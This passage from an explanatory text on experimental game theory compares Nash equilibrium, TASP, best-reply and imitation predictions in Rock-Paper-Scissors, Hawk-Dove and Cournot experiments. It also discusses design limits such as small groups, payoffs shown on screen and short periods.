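For the unstable game, the time average of the Shapley polygon (the TASP) is 24% Rock, 31% Paper and 45% Scissors, with an average payoff of 51.1. The TASP is close to the Nash equilibrium, so telling them apart takes a lot of data.

Average play in the unstable game differed significantly from the Nash equilibrium in all five treatments, including the one with reversed roles, and always in the direction of the TASP. It differed significantly from the TASP in only two treatments. Rock and Paper are equally common in the Nash equilibrium of both games, but subjects played Paper 28% of the time and Rock 23% with slow adjustment, and Rock 30% and Paper 24% when the roles were reversed. Average payoffs in the unstable game ranged from 48.8 to 50.7, above the Nash payoff of 48 but below the TASP payoff.

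This evidence favours the TASP, but less strongly than it first appears. In the *stable* game with discrete pure choices, people averaged 25% Rock, 32% Paper and 43% Scissors, which is almost the TASP of the unstable game, even though the stable game has no Shapley polygon. Logit choice with ε at about 13 would produce nearly the same shares, because noise moves play towards equal use of all three strategies, where Paper earns the most. The higher payoffs are also ambiguous, because any spread around the equilibrium in the unstable game raises the average payoff, whether or not play cycles. The direction and regularity of the rotation are better evidence for the theory than the averages.

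In an earlier experiment, *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) tried to separate the two predictions by adding Dumb, a strategy from Benaïm and colleagues' example. Players would use Dumb half the time in the Nash equilibrium but never under the TASP. Groups of 12 played in random pairs for at least 80 rounds. The data were noisy, and even in the most favourable condition, with high stakes and an unstable equilibrium, the TASP fitted only slightly better than the Nash equilibrium.

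### Best replies, noise or imitation?

We can't learn much from Hawk-Dove experiments about whether people calculate or copy, because when both strategies are in use, someone who copies the higher earners usually moves the same way as someone who chooses the best reply. With three strategies, the two rules make different predictions. In the unstable Rock-Paper-Scissors game, the replicator dynamics, which can describe imitation, predict cycles that grow until they reach the edges of the triangle. Exact best-reply dynamics predict a smaller cycle, the Shapley polygon, and noisy best-reply dynamics predict an even smaller one. The cycles observed in experiments fit noisy best replies.

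Other comparisons are less decisive. *Eigen mode selection in human subject game experiment* (2022) studies games complex enough to have several possible patterns of rotation. The replicator eigenvalues and a calculation based on myopic best replies both predict, at least qualitatively, which patterns appear.

*Evolving Rules* (2025) reviews earlier work on Cournot competition, where the contrast is sharper. Firms that choose best replies reach the Nash equilibrium, while firms that copy the most profitable rival reach the competitive outcome, where price equals cost. Imitation leads there because whoever produces more earns more as long as the price is above cost. In the earlier duopoly example, each firm produces 1/3 under best replies and would produce 1/2 under imitation. Both rules frequently appear in experiments, in proportions that depend on the information people have. There is also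 evidence that the same person uses both.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that imitation alone does not explain up to 38% of people's strategy changes. Some of the remaining changes may be best replies, since the best reply may be the same strategy a successful neighbour is using.

Noisy best replies describe behaviour well when people can see what each option would earn, but not in general. Stephenson (2018), in *Coordination and evolutionary dynamics*, found a more basic problem for the stability theory. Participants played three attacker–defender games in continuous time. The games had the same equilibrium but gave players no, weak or strong incentives to coordinate. Play clustered tightly around the equilibrium in the first two games but was widely dispersed when the incentives were strong. Models that traced the whole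 adjustment process predicted this difference, while the usual stability criteria did not. People also often switched to strategies that were earning less, which exact best replies and many other standard models rule out.

### Small groups, visible payoffs and short periods

The theory concerns populations so large that one person's choice has a negligible effect on the others, but these experiments used between 8 and 24 people. In very small groups, people can influence one another. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea had pairs play the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is always the best reply, and let them switch actions at any time during 60-second periods. The pairs cooperated at very high rates, presumably because a partner could retaliate at once.

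Larger groups weaken this motive but don't remove it. In a Dove population of six, at least five people would have to play Hawk before the other side had a reason to give way. Each would lose 3 in the meantime but could later earn 15. Oprea and colleagues noticed a burst of Hawk play at the start of two-population periods, which faded as the period went on. They interpreted it as a vendetta and asked whether such vendettas would disappear in larger populations.

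The experimenters' main reply is that small numbers barely change the predictions. With 12 people who do not play against themselves, the only equilibrium without randomising has exactly eight Hawks, the same two-thirds share as in an infinite population. Cason and colleagues add that their slow treatment makes eight people adjust as gradually as a large population would. Neither reply accounts for people who try to influence others.

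The screens may also have encouraged best replies, because the coloured triangle did the calculation for the participants. Cason and colleagues ask whether the triangle was crucial. It was not enough by itself to produce clear cycles, since it was also shown in the discrete treatments, where cycles were faint, but it may still be necessary. Outside the laboratory, people often have to judge a strategy from a few attempts, and two populations can then keep mixing, as under the sampling dynamics described earlier. Experiments that display the full state cannot test whether this happens.

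Periods of two to three and a half minutes are short for testing a theory about the long run. The experimenters respond that people who can switch at any moment can adjust a great deal in that time. In Hawk-Dove, a single population settled within seconds, but two populations were still moving apart when the two minutes ended. With 210 seconds and twice as many people in each population, Benndorf and colleagues observed an average gap of 0.93 between the populations, compared with 0.60 in the shorter experiment. The extra time probably helped, but the two designs differ in too many other ways to be sure.
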